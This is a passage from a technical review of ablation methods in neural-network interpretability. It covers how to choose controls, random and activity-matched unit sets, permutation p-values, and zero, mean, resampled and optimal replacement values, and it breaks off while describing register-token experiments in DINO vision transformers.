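Bau and colleagues ranked their units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on validation images, so the drop to 53.5% is not inflated in the way described above. Using the training images, of which Places has about 4,900 per class, also makes the ranking less noisy and leaves all the validation images for the test.

One drawback of ranking units by their effect on training images is that the network has already learned from those images, so the units that matter for them may differ slightly from those that matter for new ones. Zhao and Zhang compared rankings based on 100 training images, 1,000 training images and 50 validation images. The two training rankings gave almost identical results, while removing units in the order of the validation ranking lowered accuracy more slowly. They attributed this to the network not having seen the validation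 images, but that ranking could also be less accurate because it used fewer images.

Researchers could run the same search for a different class. For example, they could find the ten units whose removal most reduces accuracy on kitchens, remove them and measure accuracy on ski resorts. This is a stricter comparison than removing random units because an equally thorough search selected these units, and they matter a great deal to at least one class. If removing them reduced accuracy on ski resorts as much as removing the ski-resort units did, the ski-resort units would probably be important to classes in general.

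This comparison also needs images that neither search has used. Otherwise, noise in the ski-resort images would favor the ski-resort units over the kitchen units. Researchers also need to try many classes, since units that matter to another snowy scene should matter to ski resorts too. A complete comparison would be a grid showing how much removing the units chosen for each class hurts every other class. Both groups had already chosen units for all the classes, so they could have filled in the grid without new searches.

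Bau and colleagues found that removing the 492 least important units lowered the ski-resort score by 3.7 points, while removing the 20 most important lowered it by 27.9. The number of units removed therefore cannot explain the damage. But the least important units were also chosen for their effect, in this case for doing little harm when removed, and removing some of them even improved accuracy on the class. The gap between the two groups therefore exaggerates how much the top 20 differ from typical units. Comparing them with random sets of 20 would show that difference better.

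Each of the two groups used some of these comparisons, but neither used all of them:

| Comparison | Zhou and colleagues | Bau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random units from the same layer | Yes | None in the main text |
| Separate images for choosing and testing | None described | Yes |
| Units chosen for a different class | No | No |
| Least important units | No | Yes |

### Turning random draws into a p-value

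A comparison with random units is more informative if it includes many random sets, because researchers can then calculate how often a random set would do as much damage as the chosen one. Suppose they remove the chosen set and, separately, n random sets of the same size from the same layer. Let r be the number of random sets that do at least as much damage as the chosen set. If the chosen set were just another random set, it would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking by damage. The probability of finishing at least as high as it did is

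p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

With ten random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if removing the chosen units eliminates accuracy on the class and removing the random ones has no effect. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets, 0.01 requires 99, and 0.001 requires 999. Zhou and colleagues described their baseline as a randomly chosen sequence. If they used only one sequence, the p-value for any single class could not be lower than 0.5.

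Using r/n instead gives a p-value of zero when no random set matches the chosen one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that this makes false positives more common than the stated threshold implies. With ten draws and a threshold of 0.05, a result would count as significant whenever r was zero, which would happen by chance 9.1% of the time.

The problem grows when researchers test many classes. If they compared each of the 365 Places classes with ten random sets, chance alone would put the chosen set ahead of all ten in about 33 classes. Dividing a threshold of 0.05 by 365 corrects for the number of tests, but reaching the corrected threshold requires at least 7,299 random sets. The same sets can serve every class, because one pass through the validation images with a set removed gives the accuracy for all 365 classes.

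According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that the draws differ from each other and from the original. Phipson and Smyth found that repeated draws make the true p-value slightly smaller than the formula's result, so the formula is slightly conservative. Repeats are very unlikely when researchers draw ten units from 256. But a single unit has only 255 alternatives, so p cannot fall below 1/256, or about 0.004, even if researchers test them all.

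Drawing more random sets does not correct for selection bias. In the imaginary network where no unit had a special role, the drops for random sets of five would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The chosen set's spurious drop of 17 points would be larger than almost all of them, so p would be close to the lowest value possible with that number of draws. The p-value is meaningful only if researchers measure the damage on images they did not use to choose the units.

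A low p-value for damage to ski resorts does not show that the damage is specific to ski resorts. To test whether it is, researchers can subtract the average loss on other classes from the loss on ski resorts, do the same for every random set, and apply the formula to these differences.

The two tests can give different answers, as they did in the language model GPT-2. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used half of the examples of a copying task to choose five attention heads (parallel parts of the attention blocks). On the other half, removing these heads did more damage than removing any of 1,000 random sets or 1,000 sets matched by layer (p = 0.001 for each). But the evidence that the damage was specific to copying was weak (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat).

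## Comparing groups of units matched for number, layer and activity

A random-unit baseline matches the number of units and their layer, but not the size of the edit. As the wheel example showed, removing a chosen unit may do more damage than removing a random one simply because the chosen unit is more active. Its weights into the next layer may also be larger, which makes removing it a larger edit.

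For a unit in a fully connected layer, the size is easy to calculate. If the unit has activation a and the next layer reads it through a list of weights w, setting the unit to zero subtracts a × w from the next layer's inputs. The length of that change is

size of edit = |a| × ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the unit's outgoing weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Removing a unit with an activation of 2.0 and an outgoing norm of 1.5 is an edit of size 3.0. If the activation is 0.3 and the norm 1.0, the size is 0.3, ten times smaller, although each edit removes one unit. Similar reasoning applies to a convolutional channel at each position of its feature map.

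### Weight norm and damage

In early work on weights, Zhou and colleagues measured the L1 norm of each unit's incoming weights, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in its filter. In their AlexNet trained on Places, removing units with a larger L1 norm tended to cause larger drops in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-affected class. Higher selectivity was associated with larger drops only in the worst-affected class.

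This AlexNet had no batch normalisation, so doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles the unit's output, and removing the unit then makes twice as large a change. The L1 norm may predict damage partly because units with large filters are more active. Differences between layers may also contribute to the correlation, since it covers all the units in the network.

Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between the L1 norm and selectivity in their ImageNet network, and a negative one in their CIFAR-10 network. They did not measure how the L1 norm relates to damage, but relied on earlier research on pruning (removing parts of a network to make it smaller), which had found a strong relationship. Selective units in the CIFAR-10 network tended to have smaller filters, which could explain some of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage if smaller filters mean smaller edits.

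However, both networks had batch normalisation, which makes the L1 norm a poor guide to activity. Doubling a filter's weights doubles both its output's deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by which the normalisation divides them, so the result is almost unchanged. The size of the edit depends instead on the normalisation's scale and shift and on the outgoing weights. The missing correlation in the ImageNet network therefore does not show that removing selective units was as large an edit as removing unselective ones.

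A newer experiment, on single weights rather than units, shows how much the size of an edit can matter. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked all the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by absolute value and altered a tenth of them at a time. Dividing the largest tenth by a constant lowered accuracy by 79.3 points, compared with 3.3 points for a random tenth. But division changes large weights more than small ones. When they instead added the same constant to each selected weight, accuracy fell by 45.2 and 6.3 points respectively, which reduced the ratio between the drops from about 24 to about 7.

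Even that comparison may be unfair, because the random tenth came from the whole network and the largest weights may be concentrated in a few layers. Chen and colleagues also zeroed weights one at a time. Of the tenth of weights that affected accuracy most, at most about 25% were also among the largest tenth, compared with 10% expected by chance. They warn that zeroing a single weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which would lower the overlap.

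### Sorting units by selectivity and activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, varied selectivity and activity together. They used four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, with 50 classes, and VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, with eight classes each. For a given class, they calculated each unit's average activation on pictures of that class (a) and on a random sample of pictures from other classes (b). They plotted a against b and rotated the axes. A rotation of 45 degrees gives

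selectivity = (a − b)/√2

magnitude = (a + b)/√2

Selectivity here is a unit's average activation on the class minus its average on others, so it depends on how active the unit is, unlike the ratio used by Morcos and colleagues. A unit that averages 4.0 on the class and 1.0 on others has a selectivity of 3.0, while one that averages 0.5 and 0.1 has a selectivity of only 0.4, although its ratio is slightly higher.

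Hayne and colleagues divided the units of each layer into four equal-sized strips by selectivity, then divided each strip into four equal-sized cells by magnitude, giving 16 cells per layer. They then set the units to zero one cell at a time and measured the damage to the class each time.

Hayne and colleagues measured damage by the rank deficit, which is the number of places the correct class falls in the network's ranking of class scores after the edit. If the correct class falls from first place to fortieth, the rank deficit for that picture is 39. They averaged the deficits over all pictures of the class. This average can register damage that accuracy misses, but it does not determine accuracy. An average deficit of 60 could mean that the correct class fell 60 places for every picture, which would reduce accuracy to zero, or that it fell 600 places for a tenth of the pictures and did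 not move for the rest.

In all four networks, removing the cell highest on both selectivity and magnitude did the most damage, generally far more than removing neighbouring cells. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing other cells also did considerable damage, and in MobileNetV2 cells with high magnitude were consistently important. Damage also depended on the layer. For bookcases, the most damaging cell to remove in AlexNet was in the third convolutional layer, with a rank deficit of nearly 300. For the junco, a small bird, it was in the second fully connected layer, and no cell had a deficit above 60.

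The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the class from the activations of the units in each cell. Probes did best on cells strongly selective for the class and on cells strongly selective against it, whose units were more active on other classes. Yet zeroing the cells selective against the class had no effect on the network's ability to identify it, and zeroing many of the cells selective for it had little effect. A class can therefore be predicted from units that the network hardly needs to recognise it.

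Hayne and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments found only a weak relationship between selectivity and damage because ranking units by selectivity alone mixes active units, whose removal does a lot of damage, with quiet ones, whose removal does little.

The grid matches cells for layer and number of units, but not for activity. Each strip has its own magnitude cut-offs, so the most active quarter of one strip may be much more active than that of another. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a unit cannot be highly selective for a class without being active, while a unit with selectivity near zero can be very active or almost inactive.

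There is also a simpler possible explanation for the main result. Adding the two axes gives

selectivity + magnitude = √2 × a

so the cell that is highest on both tends to contain the units that are most active on the target class. Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on pictures of that class. Zeroing this cell was therefore probably one of the largest edits in the grid, and its size alone could have made it the most damaging. Size could also explain why units selective against the class mattered so little. They are relatively quiet on its pictures, so zeroing them removes little, but a probe can still use their quietness as evidence.

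Testing this requires a control with the same activation on the target class but no selectivity. For example, if a selective unit averages 3.0 on trucks and 0.5 on other classes, a suitable control averages 3.0 on both. The two units would lie on a diagonal of the grid, in different rows and columns. Hayne and colleagues did not compare their cells with random sets of this kind. They also did not match cells for weight norm, so edits to two equally active cells could still differ in size.

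A smaller concern is that the researchers may have measured damage on the same pictures they used to sort the units. The 2,500 pictures for AlexNet are all the validation pictures ImageNet has for the classes used, 50 per class, and the researchers describe no separate set for measuring damage. But they sorted the units by activation, not damage, so any overlap should inflate the results much less than it does when researchers search for the most damaging units.

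### Clusters of units against random groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used random groups for comparison and chose the units they studied without looking at classes. They treated the network as a graph and divided it by spectral clustering, which finds groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. They measured the strength of a connection by either the size of the weights between two units or the correlation between their activations, and they clustered either the whole network at once or each layer separately. These two choices gave four ways of dividing each network.

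They then removed one cluster at a time, or the part of it that lay in one layer, and compared the damage with that from 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They called the drop in overall accuracy "importance". Their measure of "coherence" was the range of class drops, the largest drop for any class minus the smallest. For both, they calculated an effect measure,

effect measure = 2x/(x + μ)

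where x is the value for the cluster and μ is the average for its random groups. It lies between 0 and 2, and a value of 1 means that the cluster and the random groups have the same value. If a cluster lowers accuracy by 6 points and its random groups lower it by 4 on average, the effect measure is 12/10, or 1.2. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the four ways of clustering.

| Network | Overall drop | Range of class drops |
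|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.88 to 1.12 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.81 to 1.08 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06 to 1.21 | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

For the overall drop, VGG-16 was the only network in which all four averages were above 1. In the fully connected network, both weight-based averages were above 1, but only one by more than two standard errors. One average in the small convolutional network was above 1, but by less than two standard errors. Elsewhere, the typical cluster did less damage than a random group. Even so, a minority of clusters were unusually damaging, which the averages don't show. These clusters were more common than chance would predict, including in ResNet18.

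The range of class drops was below 1 in every case. In VGG-16, removing a cluster therefore spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random group, although it did more damage overall. Hod and colleagues concluded that the clusters did not specialise in particular classes. Noise probably brings the ImageNet figures closer to 1, because it inflates the range of class drops just as it inflates the largest drop.

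An appendix reports results for a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation (methods that discourage a network from relying on a few units or large weights). Three of the network's four effect measures for the range of class drops are above 1, at 1.02 to 1.08. But the appendix prints nearly the same figures for a different experiment, which used images generated to excite each cluster, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong. The small standard errors look more like those of the image experiment, which makes these figures weak evidence that the clusters specialised.

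The random groups match the clusters only in layer and number. Clustering by weights may select strongly connected units, and removing these would be a larger edit than removing typical units. Redundancy is another possible explanation, since a cluster may contain every copy of a feature, while a random group usually leaves some copies in place. Hod and colleagues argued that redundancy was not the only cause, because clustering by correlated activity should find more redundant units but did not reliably find more important clusters.

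### Controls in vision studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent vision studies still mostly match groups by number, and sometimes by layer. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), a study of groups of units that represent visual concepts, removing the groups from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar control for channels that support the network's prediction on a particular image. These channels are likely to be active on that image, so a large difference is expected even if only activity matters.

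*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) also matches by layer. If the suspected set contains two attention heads from layer 21 and one each from layers 22 and 23, every random set does too. The researchers drew ten such sets but did not match them for activity.

The illusion experiment described earlier compared 140 chosen channels with random sets from the same layer. Another result in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* suggests that activity mattered. Removing 104 channels that were more active in the control region of the image significantly reduced the measured response to the illusion (p = 0.010), while removing 81 channels with the opposite pattern did not (p = 0.765). Removing random channels matched for activity in the control region would test whether the chosen channels had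 any effect beyond that explained by their activity there.

Another approach is to compare units chosen by the same rule for different categories. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) compares how suppressing units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and objects affects face identification. Face identification depended on the face-selective units but not on the others. Sets chosen this way are probably more alike in overall activity than a chosen set and a random one. But face-selective units are still likely to be the most active on faces, so suppressing them is still the larger edit on face images.

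### Drawing a matched random set

Studies of other kinds of network offer methods that vision researchers could adapt. *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks that solve physics equations, compares each internal feature with ten controls, chosen for the smallest summed difference in average activation and outgoing weight norm. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of a language model, matching for activity alone was not enough. Removing one attention head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with a similar activation norm, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads with a similar outgoing norm.

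The choice of images used to measure activity also matters. Suppose a wheel channel averages 3.0 on trucks and 0.5 on each of nine other classes. A control channel that averages 0.75 on every class would have the same overall average, but would be only a quarter as active on trucks. To test whether an edit harms truck recognition more than its size would explain, researchers should therefore match activity on trucks. This makes the test strict, since other channels that are very active on trucks may also help to recognise them.

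A matched random set can be drawn up as follows:

1. Use images that will not serve to measure damage. For every unit in the layer, calculate the average activation a on the target class and the outgoing weight norm ‖w‖.
2. For each chosen unit i and each remaining unit k, calculate the distance d = |ln(aᵢ/aₖ)| + |ln(‖wᵢ‖/‖wₖ‖)|. Logarithms put both properties on the same scale. If d is at most 0.2, the sizes of the two edits differ by at most 22%.
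3. For each chosen unit, pick one of the remaining units within this distance at random, without using any unit twice.
4. Remove all the matched units together and measure the damage on new images. Repeat with many matched sets.

Units with no activity on the target class need separate treatment, because the logarithm of their activity is undefined. A bigger problem is that if the chosen units are the most active in the layer, there may be no others to match them with. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which studies extremely active channels in language models, offers one solution: model how the property of interest varies with a channel's magnitude, then test whether the unusual channel lies above the value predicted from its magnitude. This relies on extrapolation if no other channel is nearly as active.

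As an invented example, suppose researchers choose three units for their selectivity for trucks and find a match for each:

| Chosen unit (a × ‖w‖) | Size | Matched unit (a × ‖w‖) | Size | Distance d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 × 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.9 × 1.6 | 3.04 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 × 2.0 | 2.40 | 1.3 × 1.8 | 2.34 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 × 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.75 × 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The sizes add up to about 6.2 for both sets, but the size of the combined edit also depends on the directions of the outgoing weights. Removing the first two chosen units together would be an edit of size 5.4 if their outgoing weights pointed the same way, 3.8 if they were at right angles and 0.6 if they were opposed. Researchers should therefore also compare the size of the combined edit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of language models, describes adding random features until the combined size is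 within a set tolerance of the target. This matches the size of the edit but not necessarily the number of features.

Suppose the combined lengths also agree. Removing the chosen units lowers accuracy on trucks by 24 points, while removing ordinary random sets lowers it by 2 points on average and removing matched sets lowers it by 15. Choosing selective units therefore appears to lower accuracy by an extra 22 points when compared with ordinary random sets, but by only 9 when compared with matched sets.

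## Zero, mean and resampled values for removed units

The edit sizes in the truck example apply only if researchers set the removed units to zero. If they replace an activation a with another constant c, the edit's size is |a − c| × ‖w‖, so it depends on the replacement value as well as the unit.

Suppose that a unit's activation is 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the other 10%, as it might be for a channel that detects wheels. Its mean is 0.5. Averaged over all images, the three usual replacement values change the unit by these amounts:

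| Replacement value | Images on which the unit changes | Mean absolute change | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean (0.5) | 100% | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Resampled | 18% | 0.9 | 4.5 |

A resampled value differs from the original only if the unit is active on one of the two images and inactive on the other, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Zero changes the fewest images, but the mean gives the smallest mean squared change. Which one does the least damage depends on the later layers. If an activation of 0.5 hardly changes their output, the mean is nearly harmless on the images without wheels. If a later unit activates whenever the wheel channel exceeds 0.3, the mean activates it on every image.

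If a unit has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean squared change is σ² + μ² when its value is replaced with zero, σ² with the mean and 2σ² with a resampled value. Zero is therefore a larger edit than resampling when |μ| > σ. For example, if μ = 5 and σ = 1, the changes are 26, 1 and 2. Register tokens, which are extra tokens that correspond to no image patch, may be such a case. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) found that replacing them with zeros did great damage, while means and shuffled values did almost none.

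The replacement value also affects how researchers should draw matched random sets. With zeros, they match units on activation times outgoing weight norm. With means, the expected squared size of the edit is σ²‖w‖², where σ² is the variance of the unit's activation and w is its outgoing weight vector. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) ranks units for removal by this quantity. Replacing the output of a very active but nearly constant unit is a large edit with zeros and a tiny one with means.

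### What each value leaves in place

Replacing a removed unit's output with its mean or a resampled value keeps whatever is constant in that output across the reference images. Setting the output to zero removes the constant part too, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, points out.

Keeping the mean has a simple effect on the next layer. Asiaee proves that if a layer reads a unit through weights w and has bias b, fixing the unit at c is equivalent to deleting it and changing the bias to

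b′ = b + c × w

*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a similar step for making networks smaller. If a unit outputs almost the same number on every image, one can add its contribution to the next layer's biases and remove the unit.

The wheel hypothesis is about how the channel's output differs between pictures with and without wheels, so the mean suits it better in this respect. Zero is a more direct test of whether the network can do without everything the unit supplies, including the constant. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zeros for this purpose and treats a large effect only as evidence that the network needs the component when it is removed completely. In its preliminary experiments, the practical versions of mean replacement often distinguished poorly between groups of attention heads.

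Researchers also have to decide what to average over. Kousar and Zia note that averaging over images alone keeps a fixed pattern across positions, while averaging over both images and tokens removes it.

Setting the wheel channel to zero or its mean can supply evidence against wheels as well as remove evidence for them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), another study of language models, places replacement values on a scale between a unit's activations on two contrasting inputs, with the midpoint as the neutral value. If the wheel channel outputs 5 on a truck and 0 on a boat, the midpoint is 2.5. Zero is the boat's value, and the mean, 0.5, lies four-fifths of the way from the midpoint to it, so using either value on the truck supplies evidence against wheels. The midpoint may not be a safe choice either, because this channel never outputs 2.5 on a real image.

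### Zero against the mean

Morcos and colleagues cumulatively removed feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing each map with either zeros or its mean over the training images, calculated separately for each element. Zeros did significantly less damage, so the researchers used them in all their other ablation experiments.

They did not establish why, but the wheel example suggests a possible reason, which they did not test. After a ReLU, many channels may output zero on most images, and the mean of such a channel is a small positive number that it rarely outputs. Suppose that 100 channels behave like the wheel channel and are active independently. A typical image activates about ten of them at 5, whereas mean replacement sets all 100 to 0.5 on every image. Setting all 100 to zero also produces an unusual combination, but each channel then has a value that it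 takes 90% of the time. Morcos and colleagues expected accuracy to suffer drastically if a unit were fixed at a value that it was very unlikely to take.

One might also expect the opposite result, because zeros shift the average input to the next convolution, while mean replacement leaves it unchanged. With mean replacement, the convolution's average output therefore still matches the frozen means in the batch normalisation that follows. Comparing channels that are usually silent with channels that are usually active would show whether sparseness explains the result.

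The effect of mean replacement also depends on whether researchers take the mean before or after the ReLU. If the wheel channel's value before the ReLU is −5 on 90% of images and 5 on the rest, the mean is −4, which the ReLU turns into zero. Mean replacement before the ReLU would then be identical to zero replacement after it.

In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025) found a large advantage for means over zeros in DeiT-Base, a vision transformer that classified 81.73% of ImageNet images correctly. They removed half of the hidden units in its MLP blocks, choosing those whose activations varied least. Without any further training, accuracy fell by 55.7 points to 26.04% with zeros, and by 15.3 points to 66.40% when they added the units' means to the next layer's biases. Nearly three-quarters of the loss of accuracy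 with zeros therefore came from removing the units' average contribution, which is the same for every image.

Unlike the CIFAR-10 networks, DeiT uses GELU, which turns many negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero, so zero is not a natural resting value for its units. Choosing units with low variance also favoured the mean. For a unit with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, replacing its values with zero produces a mean squared change 37 times as large as replacing them with the mean. For the wheel channel, the change is only 1.1 times as large. Choosing low-variance units tends to leave out units like the wheel channel, which vary a lot between images and are the ones researchers are most likely to want to test. The DeiT result therefore does not establish that the mean is the less damaging choice for class-selective units.

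Berisha and colleagues also fine-tuned the reduced networks, training them a little further. After ten passes through the training images, the version with zeros reached 80.62% and the version with means 80.99%, which narrowed the gap between them from 40 points to less than half a point. Asiaee saw the same recovery in the smaller DeiT-Tiny after removing units from the MLP in its last block. After fine-tuning, accuracy was within 0.7 points of the intact network's 84.62% for every method of choosing units, including random choice. Accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore a poor measure of what the removed units did or how much damage a replacement value caused.

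### Half the attention units of a vision transformer

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, avoided the selection problem by removing units at random from the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Their units were the values each attention head computes just before its output matrix. No activation function skews these values towards positive numbers.

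Besides zero and the mean, they tested each unit's most common value, which they found by sorting its activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. For the wheel channel, this would be approximately zero. They also ran the network on images made of random pixels and copied the resulting activations. With half of the units removed, accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images was as follows, with the spread over three random selections of units:

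| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 80.3% |
| Zero | 48.7% ± 2.5 |
| Mean | 48.7% ± 5.4 |
| Most common value | 47.7% ± 3.6 |
| Activations from random-pixel images | 39.3% ± 1.8 |

Pochinkov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between replacing the values of removed units with zero, the mean or the most common value. The choice of units mattered more than the choice among these replacements. But with only three selections and a spread of several points, they could have missed a modest difference.

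The three edits may also agree because they set most units to nearly the same value. The researchers report that most attention units have roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, although the examples they plot come from a language model. For a unit like that, zero, the mean and the most common value are almost the same number. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens when these values differ.

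Results from language models fit this explanation. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the damage from setting units to zero and the damage from setting them to a mean correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models whose mean activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means were often far from zero. However, the paper describes its replacement value as a single mean over all units in all layers. If that mean is almost zero, the two edits are nearly the same regardless of the individual units' activations.

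The lower accuracy with random-pixel images is harder to interpret. Ordinary resampling causes twice the mean squared change that mean replacement does, so some additional damage is plausible. But random pixels look nothing like the training photographs, and the activations they produce may themselves be out of distribution. Copying activations from other photographs would show how much of the 9.4-point difference from zero replacement is due to resampling itself. Removing more units would not help, since accuracy was below 1% with every replacement value once 90% of the units were removed.

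The replacement value can matter much more in keep-only tests than in removal tests. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only selected components of a language model, only 5% of predictions survived with means, slightly fewer with resampled values, and far more with zeros. Conflicting information from another input therefore cannot be the main reason that resampled values did so much worse than zeros. Removing the same components instead gave results that agreed to within seven points for all three values. Bau and colleagues used zeros when they kept only 20 of 512 units for ski resorts, so their score of 77.7% might have been quite different with means.

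### Optimal ablation

If zero, the mean and resampled values give three different drops in accuracy, researchers need a reason to prefer one of them. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which writes whichever constant does the least damage. They define it as

a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the intact network's output on image X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over images.

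Their argument depends on the distinction between deletion (lost information) and spoofing (false or inconsistent information). A constant carries no information about the particular image, so every constant deletes the same amount. Any extra damage that one constant does over another must therefore come from spoofing, and the least damaging constant gives the closest available estimate of the damage from deletion.

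The same reasoning covers resampling, because the donor image is independent of the image being classified. The expected damage from resampling is the average damage from writing each possible value as a constant, weighted by how often it is drawn, and the best constant does no more damage than that. In the wheel channel, writing 0 on every image gives a mean squared change of 2.5, and writing 5 gives 22.5. Resampling draws 0 nine times out of ten, so its mean squared change is 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 22.5 = 4.5, as in the table.

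Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing with a network that chooses between two labels using a single component. Without information from that component, the network should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from an input with the other label, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite.

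The best constant is the mean if the network's output depends linearly on the component and L is squared distance. Later layers are usually far from linear, so the mean may be a poor choice. Asiaee gives an approximation for a single unit:

c* = (Σ hₛaₛ − Σ gₛ) / Σ hₛ

Here aₛ is the unit's activation on image s, gₛ is the slope of the loss with respect to that activation, and hₛ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The formula holds only if the curvatures have a positive sum. If every slope is zero and every curvature is the same, c* is the mean activation. If the slopes are zero but the curvature is three times as large on images without wheels, because the later layers are more sensitive there, the best constant for the wheel channel falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If the curvature is instead three times as large on images with wheels, the best constant rises to 1.25.

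Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on language models. In GPT-2-small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP block did 11.1% as much damage as replacement with zeros, 33.0% as much as replacement with means, and 17.7% as much as replacement with resampled values. They attribute about two-thirds of the damage from mean replacement in a typical component to spoofing. These proportions may not apply to convolutional channels, for which zero is often a normal value.

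Optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing, because no constant is neutral if every value of a component strongly indicates something about the image. It can also understate a component's importance, because the constants may bring into use mechanisms that the network did not previously rely on for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely to matter much for complex tasks.

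Because of the equivalence with a bias edit, fitting constants for removed units amounts to retraining the next layer's biases within limits, which is a further reason for caution. Fitting one constant can repair only a little of the damage, but a keep-only test that replaces 492 units has 492 constants to adjust. The choice of images also matters, as it does for a mean. If researchers fit the wheel channel's constant on trucks alone, removing the channel will appear to do almost no damage. Constants fitted to a single class can also push the network towards that class's label whatever the image contains. To test the role of units in recognising trucks, researchers should fit the constants on images of all classes and measure the damage on new images.

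The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. No exact formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The best constant for a unit also depends on which other units are missing, so each set of removed units needs its own fit. Comparing the chosen set with 1,000 random sets therefore requires 1,001 fits. The random sets need fitted constants too, because setting their units to zero would reduce the damage only for the chosen units and make them look less important than they are.

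## Replacing register tokens in DINO vision transformers

Register tokens are extra tokens that a vision transformer processes along with the class token and the patch tokens. Each starts as a learned vector that is the same for every picture and doesn't correspond to any part of the image. In the network, it can collect information about the picture from the other tokens. To test whether DINO networks, which learn from pictures without labels, need that information, Parodi and colleagues replaced the register tokens' values. Of the replacements they tried, only zeros did much damage.

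### Why vision transformers have registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found outlier patch tokens in large DINOv2 networks. In the largest network, about 2% of patch tokens had roughly ten times the norm of the others. These outliers appeared mostly on plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. A linear classifier could identify a token's position 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the time for outliers. Outliers were more useful for identifying types of aircraft, with a classifier reaching 79.1% accuracy from a single outlier token and 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole picture.

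This makes the network lose local information about those patches, so the researchers added register tokens for the same purpose and discarded them at the output. Networks trained with registers had no outliers among their patches. The ImageNet accuracy of a DINOv2 network rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but its score for locating objects in one dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early test of whether registers store information that the network needs later, in which case replacing them should lower accuracy. In four DINOv2 networks with registers, the researchers replaced every register after every layer with its mean over 10,000 training images. Accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small network, 84.8% to 85.0% in the base network and 86.3% to 86.2% in the large one, and stayed at 87.0% in the giant one. The researchers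 concluded that registers act as learned biases, which contribute the same thing whatever the image shows.

Parodi and colleagues write that earlier register studies lacked controls of this kind, but the 2024 experiment included one. Their work adds a direct comparison with zeros, two further replacement values, the newer DINOv3 networks and tasks that depend on the patch tokens.

### Four replacements and four tasks

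The researchers compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers and DINOv3, which also has four. They used two sizes, ViT-S (21 million weights) and ViT-B (86 million), both with 12 layers. After each layer they overwrote all the registers with one of the following:

- **Zero:** a vector of zeros.
- **Mean:** the register's average after that layer, taken over 5,000 ImageNet images.
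- **Noise:** random numbers from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each coordinate has after that layer.
- **Shuffle:** the registers of another picture in the same batch, with a new random pairing at each layer.

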